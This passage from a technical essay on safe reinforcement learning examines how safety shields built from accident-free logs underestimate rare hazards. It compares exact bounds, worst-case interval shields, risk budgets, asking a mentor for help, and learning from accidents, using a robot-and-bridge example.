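Having the network estimate how random an outcome is doesn't solve the problem either, because it has to learn that randomness from the same crossings. Seo and colleagues found that the spread their world model predicted was a poor guide to the real randomness, and they built a separate ensemble instead.

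Disagreement does give useful information about ordinary prediction errors. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026) tested a world model for robots and found that higher disagreement still went with larger errors when predictions were compared at the same number of steps ahead. The weakest of five correlations was 0.58. Vakalis found a similar rank correlation of 0.68 for one family of models when the simulated robot behaved much as it had in training, but under random actions the correlation was 0.03, indistinguishable from zero.

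*Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) reports less encouraging results for long predictions. The paper tests the type of world model used in Dreamer on four simulated robot tasks, with an ensemble of five predictors and rollouts of 50 steps. When a rollout began in an unfamiliar state, disagreement between the predictors was high at first but quickly fell to its normal level, while the error in the predicted body positions kept growing. The predictions seemed to drift back towards situations familiar from training, whether or not the real robot would have ended up there. The model also predicted higher rewards than the robot would have received. A filter based on disagreement would therefore have become more permissive as the predictions became less reliable.

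An out-of-distribution detector measures how far a situation is from the training data. It can flag a bridge that nobody has crossed, but after 100 recorded crossings, the next one closely resembles the data, so the detector doesn't flag it. Vakalis also found that distance predicts ordinary errors less well than disagreement does. On two families of models, distance had rank correlations of 0.52 and 0.14 with the error, compared with 0.78 and 0.42 for disagreement. Adding distance to disagreement, with weights fixed on another family, made the ranking slightly worse in both cases.

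These studies measured errors in typical outcomes, and none set up a rare accident that was missing from the data. The counting argument is better evidence for the bridge case because it shows that a log with no accidents contains nothing that would make the models' predictions differ.

### Searching for rare failures in simulation

If accidents are too rare to wait for, testers can use importance sampling, which makes them more frequent in a simulator and then corrects the estimate for the change. Suppose a simulator contains the fall with its true probability of 0.01. The tester raises the probability to 0.5 and gives each fall a weight of $0.01/0.5=0.02$. In 100 runs there will be about 50 falls, so the estimate is about $50\times0.02/100=0.01$. Its standard error is 0.001, compared with 0.01 for ordinary simulation, which would need about 100 times as many runs to be as precise.

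In the learned model of the bridge, the fall has probability zero. If the tester forces it to occur in half of the runs, its weight is $0/0.5=0$, so the estimated risk is still zero. An engineer can add the fall to the simulator by hand, but then has to supply its probability, which is unknown.

Adaptive stress testing uses reinforcement learning to look for the most likely sequence of disturbances that causes a failure. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025) lists aircraft collision avoidance as one of the method's first applications. It also notes that neither adaptive stress testing nor importance sampling gives a guarantee, because they may not cover every possible scenario.

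When the simulator does contain the hazard, a targeted search can find far more failures than ordinary runs do. Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, tested the planning software of a commercial self-driving truck. In the simulation, another vehicle cut in front of the truck while random noise distorted the truck's estimate of its position. Two thousand ordinary runs produced no collisions. Adaptive stress testing produced collisions in 94.6% of 300 runs. A second method, which repeatedly trained a generative model on the most dangerous noise found so far, produced nine collisions in 300 runs.

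The program was trying to cause collisions, so the 94.6% does not estimate the truck's accident rate. The program's noise was also much less likely to occur than the second method's, and its failures tended to follow a single pattern. Of the second method's nine collisions, four were physically unavoidable by the time of the crash and five were planning failures, so the search found faults worth fixing.

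All of these collisions came from errors in the perceived position of one vehicle. Warner and colleagues assumed a bell-shaped distribution for the errors, with a spread that grows with distance, and treated it as the worst that an acceptable sensor could produce. The search could choose unlikely noise, but it could not find a burst tyre or a patch of ice that the simulator lacked. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) criticises studies that report simulated failure rates without evidence that the results reflect real outcomes. This criticism matters more as search methods improve, because a long search that finds no failures looks like strong evidence of safety.

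### Testing thinly sampled permissions

A more promising test measures how much data supports each permitted action. For every permission, the team calculates the exact upper bound on the risk and checks whether the shield would still allow the action at that bound. The bridge fails because its bound after 100 clean crossings is 2.95%, far above the limit of 0.5%. Unlike the other checks, this one flags the bridge using only the clean log.

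The team can then aim its trials at the flagged actions. The bridge needs another 498 crossings without a fall to reach the required 598. If the true risk of a fall is 0.01 per crossing, there is a 99.3% chance that at least one of those 498 crossings ends in a fall. At the earlier log's rate of 50 crossings per million steps, 10,000 further steps of normal operation would include half a crossing on average. The same number of deliberate trials would be enough to test the bridge and 19 similar actions about 500 times each.

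If the budget is too small to test the whole list, it makes sense to begin with actions that the new agent uses often and the old operators rarely used, since these have the least data relative to their future use. Actions that the agent never takes can also matter, because the shield's permissions may depend on them as escape routes.

Some evidence suggests that direct tests of chosen actions reveal errors that don't show up in average scores. Vakalis started a simulated robot and a world model from the same state, gave both the same actions for five steps and compared the resulting changes in speed. For all three networks of one type, the predicted changes were less accurate than assuming the actions had no effect, even though the current speed could be read from the networks' internal codes. Five networks of another type did better but still made clear errors. Kieto likewise found the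 shortage of predicted deaths by counting particular events in the agent's own games. Both tests involved outcomes that were common enough to measure. Measuring an outcome with probability 0.01 would require repeating the same action hundreds of times.

The main drawback is that such a test risks causing the accident it is meant to detect. The team can stop testing an action after the first fall, so each dangerous action causes at most one accident, but 50 dangerous actions could cause nearly 50. A net under the bridge would make this risk acceptable for the robot, but many hazards on a public road have no equivalent safeguard.

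The list's accuracy also depends on how the model defines its states. If the model treats icy and dry crossings as the same state, 10,000 safe crossings in dry weather give the bridge an upper bound of 0.03%, even in icy weather. The bridge then passes the check, and the team uses its trials on other actions.

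## Ways to keep a shield from treating unseen outcomes as impossible

Checking permissions that rest on few samples finds a mistake after the shield has made it. An engineer can instead build the shield so that 100 crossings without a fall are never enough on their own for it to permit crossing the bridge. Because the log contains no falls, the caution has to come from a list of hazards, a margin for error, an older policy, a person or, if all of these fail, an accident.

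### Listing the possible outcomes

An engineer who knows that a robot can fall off a bridge can add the fall to the transition graph by hand. Physics and design documents supply many such transitions. To find less obvious ones, safety engineers use System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). They name the losses to prevent, work out which control actions could lead to them, and ask why those actions might occur.

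In *RL-STPA*, Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026) adapt this method to reinforcement learning. They divide a task into phases and look for actions that are too strong, too weak, badly timed, missing, or right in the wrong context. They then vary the conditions in simulation to see which of these actions cause harm. For a delivery drone in a forest, the variations include delayed sensor readings and winds of up to 40 miles per hour. In the river example, analysts using this method would probably identify the icy bridge, where crossing is the right action in the wrong context. The method gives no formal guarantee, and people must interpret the results by hand. It produces operating limits and changes to the training, so adding its findings to a shield's graph takes an extra step.

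The engineer must also assign a probability to each listed transition. Galesloot and colleagues use a minimum of $10^{-8}$, which is far too small to affect a shield with a limit of 0.005.

Adding imaginary observations works better. If the engineer adds $k$ imaginary falls and $k$ imaginary safe arrivals to the log, the estimated risk after $n$ clean crossings is

$$\frac{k}{n+2k}.$$

With $k=1$, the estimated risk of a fall drops below 0.005 after 199 crossings without a fall, and a bridge with a true risk of 0.01 has a 13.5% chance of producing such a run. With $k=3$, the estimate needs 595 crossings to drop below 0.005, almost the same as the 598 that the exact upper bound requires. The match holds only for logs without falls. If the log contains one fall, the estimate with $k=3$ drops below 0.005 at 795 crossings, while the exact bound requires 947.

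If the list of hazards is complete, a shield that forbids all risk is safe without any data. The method offers no protection against a hazard the list omits. A list can also be too long. If someone adds that the robot might trip on the detour, the shield blocks both routes.

In *Safety Through Permissibility* (Politowicz, Mazumder and Liu, 2024), the user lists forbidden actions instead of possible outcomes, so the shield needs no model of the environment. The list can be incomplete, and the agent is left to learn the remaining dangers from low rewards. The shield therefore guarantees only that the agent avoids the listed actions. The paper's analysis covers only environments where each action has a single possible outcome, which excludes the bridge.

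### Planning for the worst probability in range

The most thorough remedy is to replace each estimated probability with a range and compute the shield for the worst case within those ranges. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues give the most complete version of this method.

One method starts with a Clopper-Pearson interval for the probability of each transition. If each interval has at most a $\tau$ chance of missing the true probability, and the log has $n$ crossings without a fall, the interval for a fall runs from 0 to $1-(\tau/2)^{1/n}$. For 100 such crossings and $\tau=0.05$, the interval is 0 to 0.036 for a fall and 0.964 to 1 for reaching the far bank.

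Next comes the risk recursion, with a maximum added. Let $\mathcal P(s,a)$ be the set of all probability distributions that stay within the ranges. The worst-case risk $\beta$ is 1 in unsafe states, and elsewhere

$$\beta(s)=\min_a\ \max_{\mu\in\mathcal P(s,a)}\ \sum_{s'}\mu(s')\,\beta(s').$$

To find the worst distribution, the program sets each outcome's probability to the lower end of its range and gives the remaining probability to the most dangerous outcomes first. On the bridge, 0.964 goes to the far bank and the remaining 0.036 goes to the fall. The worst-case risk of crossing is 0.036, about seven times the limit, so the shield blocks the bridge. The program does not have to solve the equation exactly, because any $\beta$ that is at least as large as the right-hand side in every state is a valid upper bound on the risk.

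The shield blocks the bridge until the log has the 598 clean crossings calculated earlier, or 736 with the two-sided interval that Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use. The table compares the methods for a single crossing with a limit of 0.005.

| How the shield estimates the risk of a fall | Clean crossings needed to open the bridge | Chance that a bridge with risk 0.01 gets that far |
|---|---|---|
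| Observed frequency | 1 | 99% |
| One imaginary fall and one imaginary safe arrival | 199 | 13.5% |
| Exact one-sided bound, 95% | 598 | 0.25% |
| Exact two-sided interval, 95% | 736 | 0.06% |
| The same, with the 5% divided among 1,000 transitions | 2,115 | less than one in a billion |
| Hoeffding's inequality, as in Galesloot and colleagues | about 75,000 | practically 0 |

The chance in the third row is much lower than 5% because the 5% applies to a bridge whose risk is exactly at the limit.

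### A budget for the whole run

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues limit the risk of the whole run, not of each decision. Their shield keeps a budget $y$, the probability of harm that it can still permit, which starts at the overall limit $p$. Before each step, the agent chooses an action and also assigns a budget $v(s')$ to every state that might follow. The shield accepts the choice if each $v(s')$ is at least $\beta(s')$ and

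$$\max_{\mu\in\mathcal P(s,a)}\ \sum_{s'}\mu(s')\,v(s')\le y.$$

When the agent arrives in a state, that state's budget becomes the new $y$. An unsafe state always has a budget of 1, because its $\beta$ is 1.

Suppose the limit for the whole run is 5% and the log has 598 clean crossings, so the upper bound on the probability of a fall is about 0.005. A crossing with budget $y$ has to satisfy $0.005\times 1+0.995\,v\le y$, where $v$ is the budget left on the far bank, so $v$ can be at most $(y-0.005)/0.995$. If the robot keeps crossing back and forth, its budget falls from 0.05 to 0.045 after one crossing and to 0.001 after ten. The shield blocks the eleventh, and from then on the robot has to take the detour. The size of the limit also matters, since a 5% limit would allow one crossing after only 100 clean ones, when the upper bound is 3.6%.

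The agent has to assign budgets to states it may never reach because a shield that uses only the path actually taken cannot stop every unsafe plan without interfering with some safe ones. Heck and colleagues prove this with an example of the following form. Suppose the wind sends the robot to one of two bridges with equal probability, both bridges are certain to collapse, and the risk limit is 50%. A plan to cross only the left bridge is within the limit, and so is a plan to cross only the right one, but a plan to cross whichever bridge the robot reaches is not. Once the robot is at the left bridge, such a shield cannot determine whether the robot would also have crossed the right one. Budgets solve this problem because the robot has to commit in advance to a budget of 1 for one bridge and 0 for the other.

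### What the soundness theorem requires

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that an agent that follows these rules comes to harm with probability at most $p$ in the real environment. The theorem has three main conditions:

- the ranges contain the true probabilities for every state and action of the finite abstraction
- the worst-case risk from the starting state is at most $p$, so that at least one acceptable plan exists
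- the agent obeys the shield at every step

If the model has $\psi$ transitions and each range has a chance $\tau$ of missing the true probability, all the ranges contain their true probabilities with probability at least $1-\psi\tau$.

The main difficulty is ensuring that the ranges contain the true transition probabilities. This condition fails if a supplied graph omits the fall. Without a supplied graph, the method needs the $p_{\min}$ test to rule out unseen transitions, and the condition fails if a hazard is rarer than $p_{\min}$. It can also fail when the abstraction merges icy and dry crossings, because the merged state has no single probability of a fall.

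The limit $p$ applies to each run, including training runs. With $p=0.05$, a thousand training episodes could include about 50 accidents without violating the guarantee.

A counterpart to the theorem guarantees that the shield permits every plan that is safe for all probabilities in the ranges, if the program computes $\beta$ exactly and the abstraction loses no relevant information. Any excess caution then comes from wide ranges, which more data would narrow. Collecting that data is the main difficulty, because real crossings are much harder to obtain than the simulated samples in the experiments.

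*Optimization-Based Robust Permissive Synthesis for Interval MDPs* (2025) describes an alternative that needs no budget at run time. It uses integer programming to select in advance a set of allowed actions for each state, so that any fixed choice from these sets meets the specification for all probabilities in the ranges. In the example with two collapsing bridges, this method would have to close one of the bridges beforehand.

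### Working from a fixed dataset

Galesloot and colleagues build their shield from a log that someone else recorded, without further trials. They assume that the transition graph and the unsafe states are known. Each range is a point estimate, calculated with some imaginary observations added to the data, plus or minus a margin from Hoeffding's inequality. The shield applies a fixed limit to each decision and ignores past risk. If no action meets the limit, it allows the actions closest to meeting it.

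They combine the shield with baseline bootstrapping, whose fallback would otherwise be only as safe as the old policy. The shield also applies to the old policy, moving the probability of each blocked action to the allowed ones. In the example where the old policy crossed a poorly sampled bridge on 30% of trips, the new policy would always take the detour, provided the detour meets the limit.

The experiments compared policies with and without the shield on four benchmarks, with 1,000 runs of each experiment:

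| Benchmark | States | Danger | Limit on risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random MDPs | 50 | trap states | 0.2 |
| Wet Chicken | 26 | a boat going over a waterfall | 0.2 |
| Frozen Lake | 64 | holes in slippery ice | 0.2 |
| Pacman | about 118,000 | two ghosts that move at random | 0.01 |

With small datasets, the shielded policies earned more reward on average than the unshielded ones, and the gains were generally larger in the worst 1% of runs. In Pacman, the worst ten of the 1,000 shielded runs did better than the average unshielded run at every dataset size. With enough data, both earned similar rewards, so the shield did not seem to prevent good performance.

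The evidence on safety is less direct, because Galesloot and colleagues infer safety from the rewards. Only unsafe states have negative rewards, so a policy with a negative average reward must sometimes reach one. The shielded policies' averages stayed above zero in three of the four benchmarks and started slightly below zero in the random MDPs. But a policy with a positive average can still reach unsafe states if it collects enough reward in other states.

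The formal guarantee also probably did not apply to the small datasets, where the shield helped most. The theorem assumes that every state has an action within the limit. A state-action pair needs about 120 observations before its margin drops below 0.2 in a model the size of Frozen Lake, and more than 80,000 before it drops below 0.01 in Pacman. With less data, the shield probably relied on the supplied graph and on its rule for states where no action meets the limit. In Frozen Lake, the agent can slip only sideways, so the graph alone shows that some moves cannot end in a hole. With little data, the shielded agent avoided the holes and never reached the goal, which fits this explanation. If that explanation is right, these results are better evidence for supplying a graph than for using ranges.

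More data can also make this shield less strict. In some benchmarks, the old policy did worse under a shield built from a larger dataset, because narrower ranges brought more actions within the fixed limit, which Galesloot and colleagues had chosen to suit small datasets.

### When data are too thin

A simpler rule is to block any action observed fewer than a set number of times. It needs only a count, but the threshold has to be large enough for the hazard. Galesloot and colleagues used a threshold of 7 for Wet Chicken and 3 for the other benchmarks. In their method, the threshold guards against poor estimates of reward, and the ranges are there for safety. A bridge with a risk of 0.01 has a 92% chance of eight clean crossings, so a threshold of 7 would almost never block it. A threshold of 598 would protect as well as the exact bound when the log is clean, but it would also allow a bridge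 with 20 falls in 600 crossings. The exact bound uses the same data and accounts for the falls.

The agent can also hand control to a person. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent that can ask a mentor what to do at any step. The paper measures success by the probability that no step causes a catastrophe, because a low average risk is not enough.

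*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) proves that, in general, an agent either keeps asking a mentor for help at a steady rate forever or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case. Under extra conditions, the agent can ask less and less often while its total added risk, compared with the mentor's, approaches zero. These include that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class simple enough to learn, and that advice for one situation is nearly as good in a similar one. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) extends the idea to environments where mistakes are permanent. Its agent acts on its own only when the situation is close to one it has already asked about, and otherwise asks for help.

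The guarantee depends on what the mentor knows. The agent becomes nearly as good as the mentor at avoiding falls, so if the mentor thinks the bridge is safe and crosses it, the agent will learn to cross it too. The similarity condition can also fail, as when ice forms at the freezing point. The method also takes up the mentor's time, especially at the start, when almost every situation is new.

### Learning from an accident

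Shperberg, Liu and Stone (2022), in *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects*, accept that some accidents will happen and try to prevent repeats. Whenever an action proves catastrophic, their program adds the state and action to a table, and the shield blocks that action in that state from then on. Several agents can share one table. If ten robots each face the same 50 hazards, they could have up to 500 accidents with separate tables, but only about 50 with a shared one.

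The test environment was a small grid world where patches of lava appear at random, with about 94% of episodes free of lava. Over five runs, the agent with the table never repeated a mistake, while every other method repeated at least one within 200 episodes. It was the only one to converge to the best policy. Two versions of a risk-averse method made fewer mistakes, but only because they learned to stand almost still. When ten agents shared a table, they reached the best policy about ten times faster than with separate tables.

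The method requires a limited number of distinct states, and someone has to identify the action that caused each accident, which can be difficult. For example, on the narrow track where the robot can't turn round, the robot falls on the bridge, but its mistake was leaving the fork. A table that blocks only the crossing would leave the next robot stranded on the track.

Adding the fall to the model and recomputing the shield avoids this problem, because the recursion passes the higher risk back to the fork. But recomputing from observed frequencies does not always block the bridge. After 100 crossings without a fall, there is a 37% chance that the first fall comes after the 200th crossing. In that case, the estimated risk of a fall is still below 0.005 after the accident, so the shield continues to allow the bridge. A table would block the bridge, but permanently, as would a shield that forbids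 all risk.

### How much caution is too much

The main objection to worst-case shields is that they block too many actions for the agent to do its job, as happened in slippery Pacman with small samples. The bridge shield also prevents the robot from collecting the data it needs before it can cross. The shield allows no crossings until the log contains 598 without incident, so even a perfectly safe bridge stays closed unless the data come from elsewhere.

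Correct probabilities do not remove all of a shield's caution. Heck and colleagues tested a shield that was given the true probabilities but assumed the agent would act as dangerously as possible on every path it did not take. In their experiments, this shield permitted the same actions as one that forbids all risk. They get a more permissive shield by approving particular plans one at a time, but this can require large sets of recorded decisions.

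One reply to the objection is to use an optimistic shield, which compares the lower end of the range with the limit. The lower end is zero until the first fall, so the shield opens the bridge at once, but it is also slow to close the bridge. If falls occur at exactly the true rate of 0.01, the 95% lower bound rises above 0.005 only after about nine falls in 900 crossings. Brorholt and colleagues suggest starting with an optimistic shield and gradually making it stricter, which would reduce this delay but not remove it.

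They also let the agent explore outside the shield. At each step, it had a 5% chance of choosing at random from all actions, including blocked ones. In two of their five environments, agents that explored only allowed actions failed to find better routes. With two actions on the near bank, this rule would send the robot over a blocked bridge on 2.5% of trips. Collecting 598 crossings would take about 24,000 trips, and if each crossing had a 0.01 risk of a fall, the robot would fall after about 4,000 trips on average.

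Other methods aim to let an agent explore without taking unacceptable risks. The agent in *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (2025) plans optimistically to visit places where it expects to learn something, but it follows only policies that are safe under every model consistent with the data. In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026), Wendl, As and colleagues start from an existing cautious policy. At each step, their program adds the harm so far to a pessimistic forecast of the harm still to come if the cautious policy takes over after the next action. If the total reaches a set limit, the cautious policy takes over immediately. They prove that, with high probability, expected harm stays within the limit in every training episode, and they report good results in simulation and on real hardware.

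The proof assumes a safe starting policy, a model with reliable error margins, dynamics that change smoothly, and random disturbances that follow the same bell-shaped distribution in every state. The last assumption fails if the robot has a 1% chance of falling on the bridge and no chance on the bank. Safe exploration works when nearby safe experience helps predict what would happen in the dangerous place, as when a car learns its braking distance at gradually higher speeds. But a robot walking along the river bank learns very little about how often it would fall off the bridge.

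A simulator can also supply crossings, if the team knows how wrong the simulated risk of a fall could be. After 2,995 simulated crossings without a fall, the upper bound on the simulated risk is 0.001. If the real risk exceeds the simulated one by at most 0.004, the bridge meets the limit of 0.005. The 0.004 has to come from real crossings or from knowledge of the bridge, so the team still needs some real evidence, but less than it would without the simulator.

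Which reply is reasonable depends mostly on how bad the first accident would be. Suppose that half of such bridges are safe, the other half have a risk of 0.01, and the robot will make 10,000 trips after a trial of up to 598 crossings. With the earlier rewards, a safe bridge gains 0.05 points per trip over the detour, or 500 points in total. A trial on a dangerous bridge almost always leads to exactly one fall, because the team stops after it. The trial is therefore worthwhile if a fall loses less than about 500 points, which is the reward for 50 successful trips. That is probably true for a cheap robot with a net below it, so refusing to test the bridge would be a waste.

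If a fall could kill someone, the trial, optimistic shields, random exploration and a table of past accidents are all unacceptable, because they may not block the bridge until after a first accident. The remaining options are the hazard list, the worst-case shield and the person. With these, the robot has to take the detour until evidence from elsewhere justifies crossing the bridge, and it loses 0.05 points per trip. Where there is no detour, the robot has to stay on the near bank.
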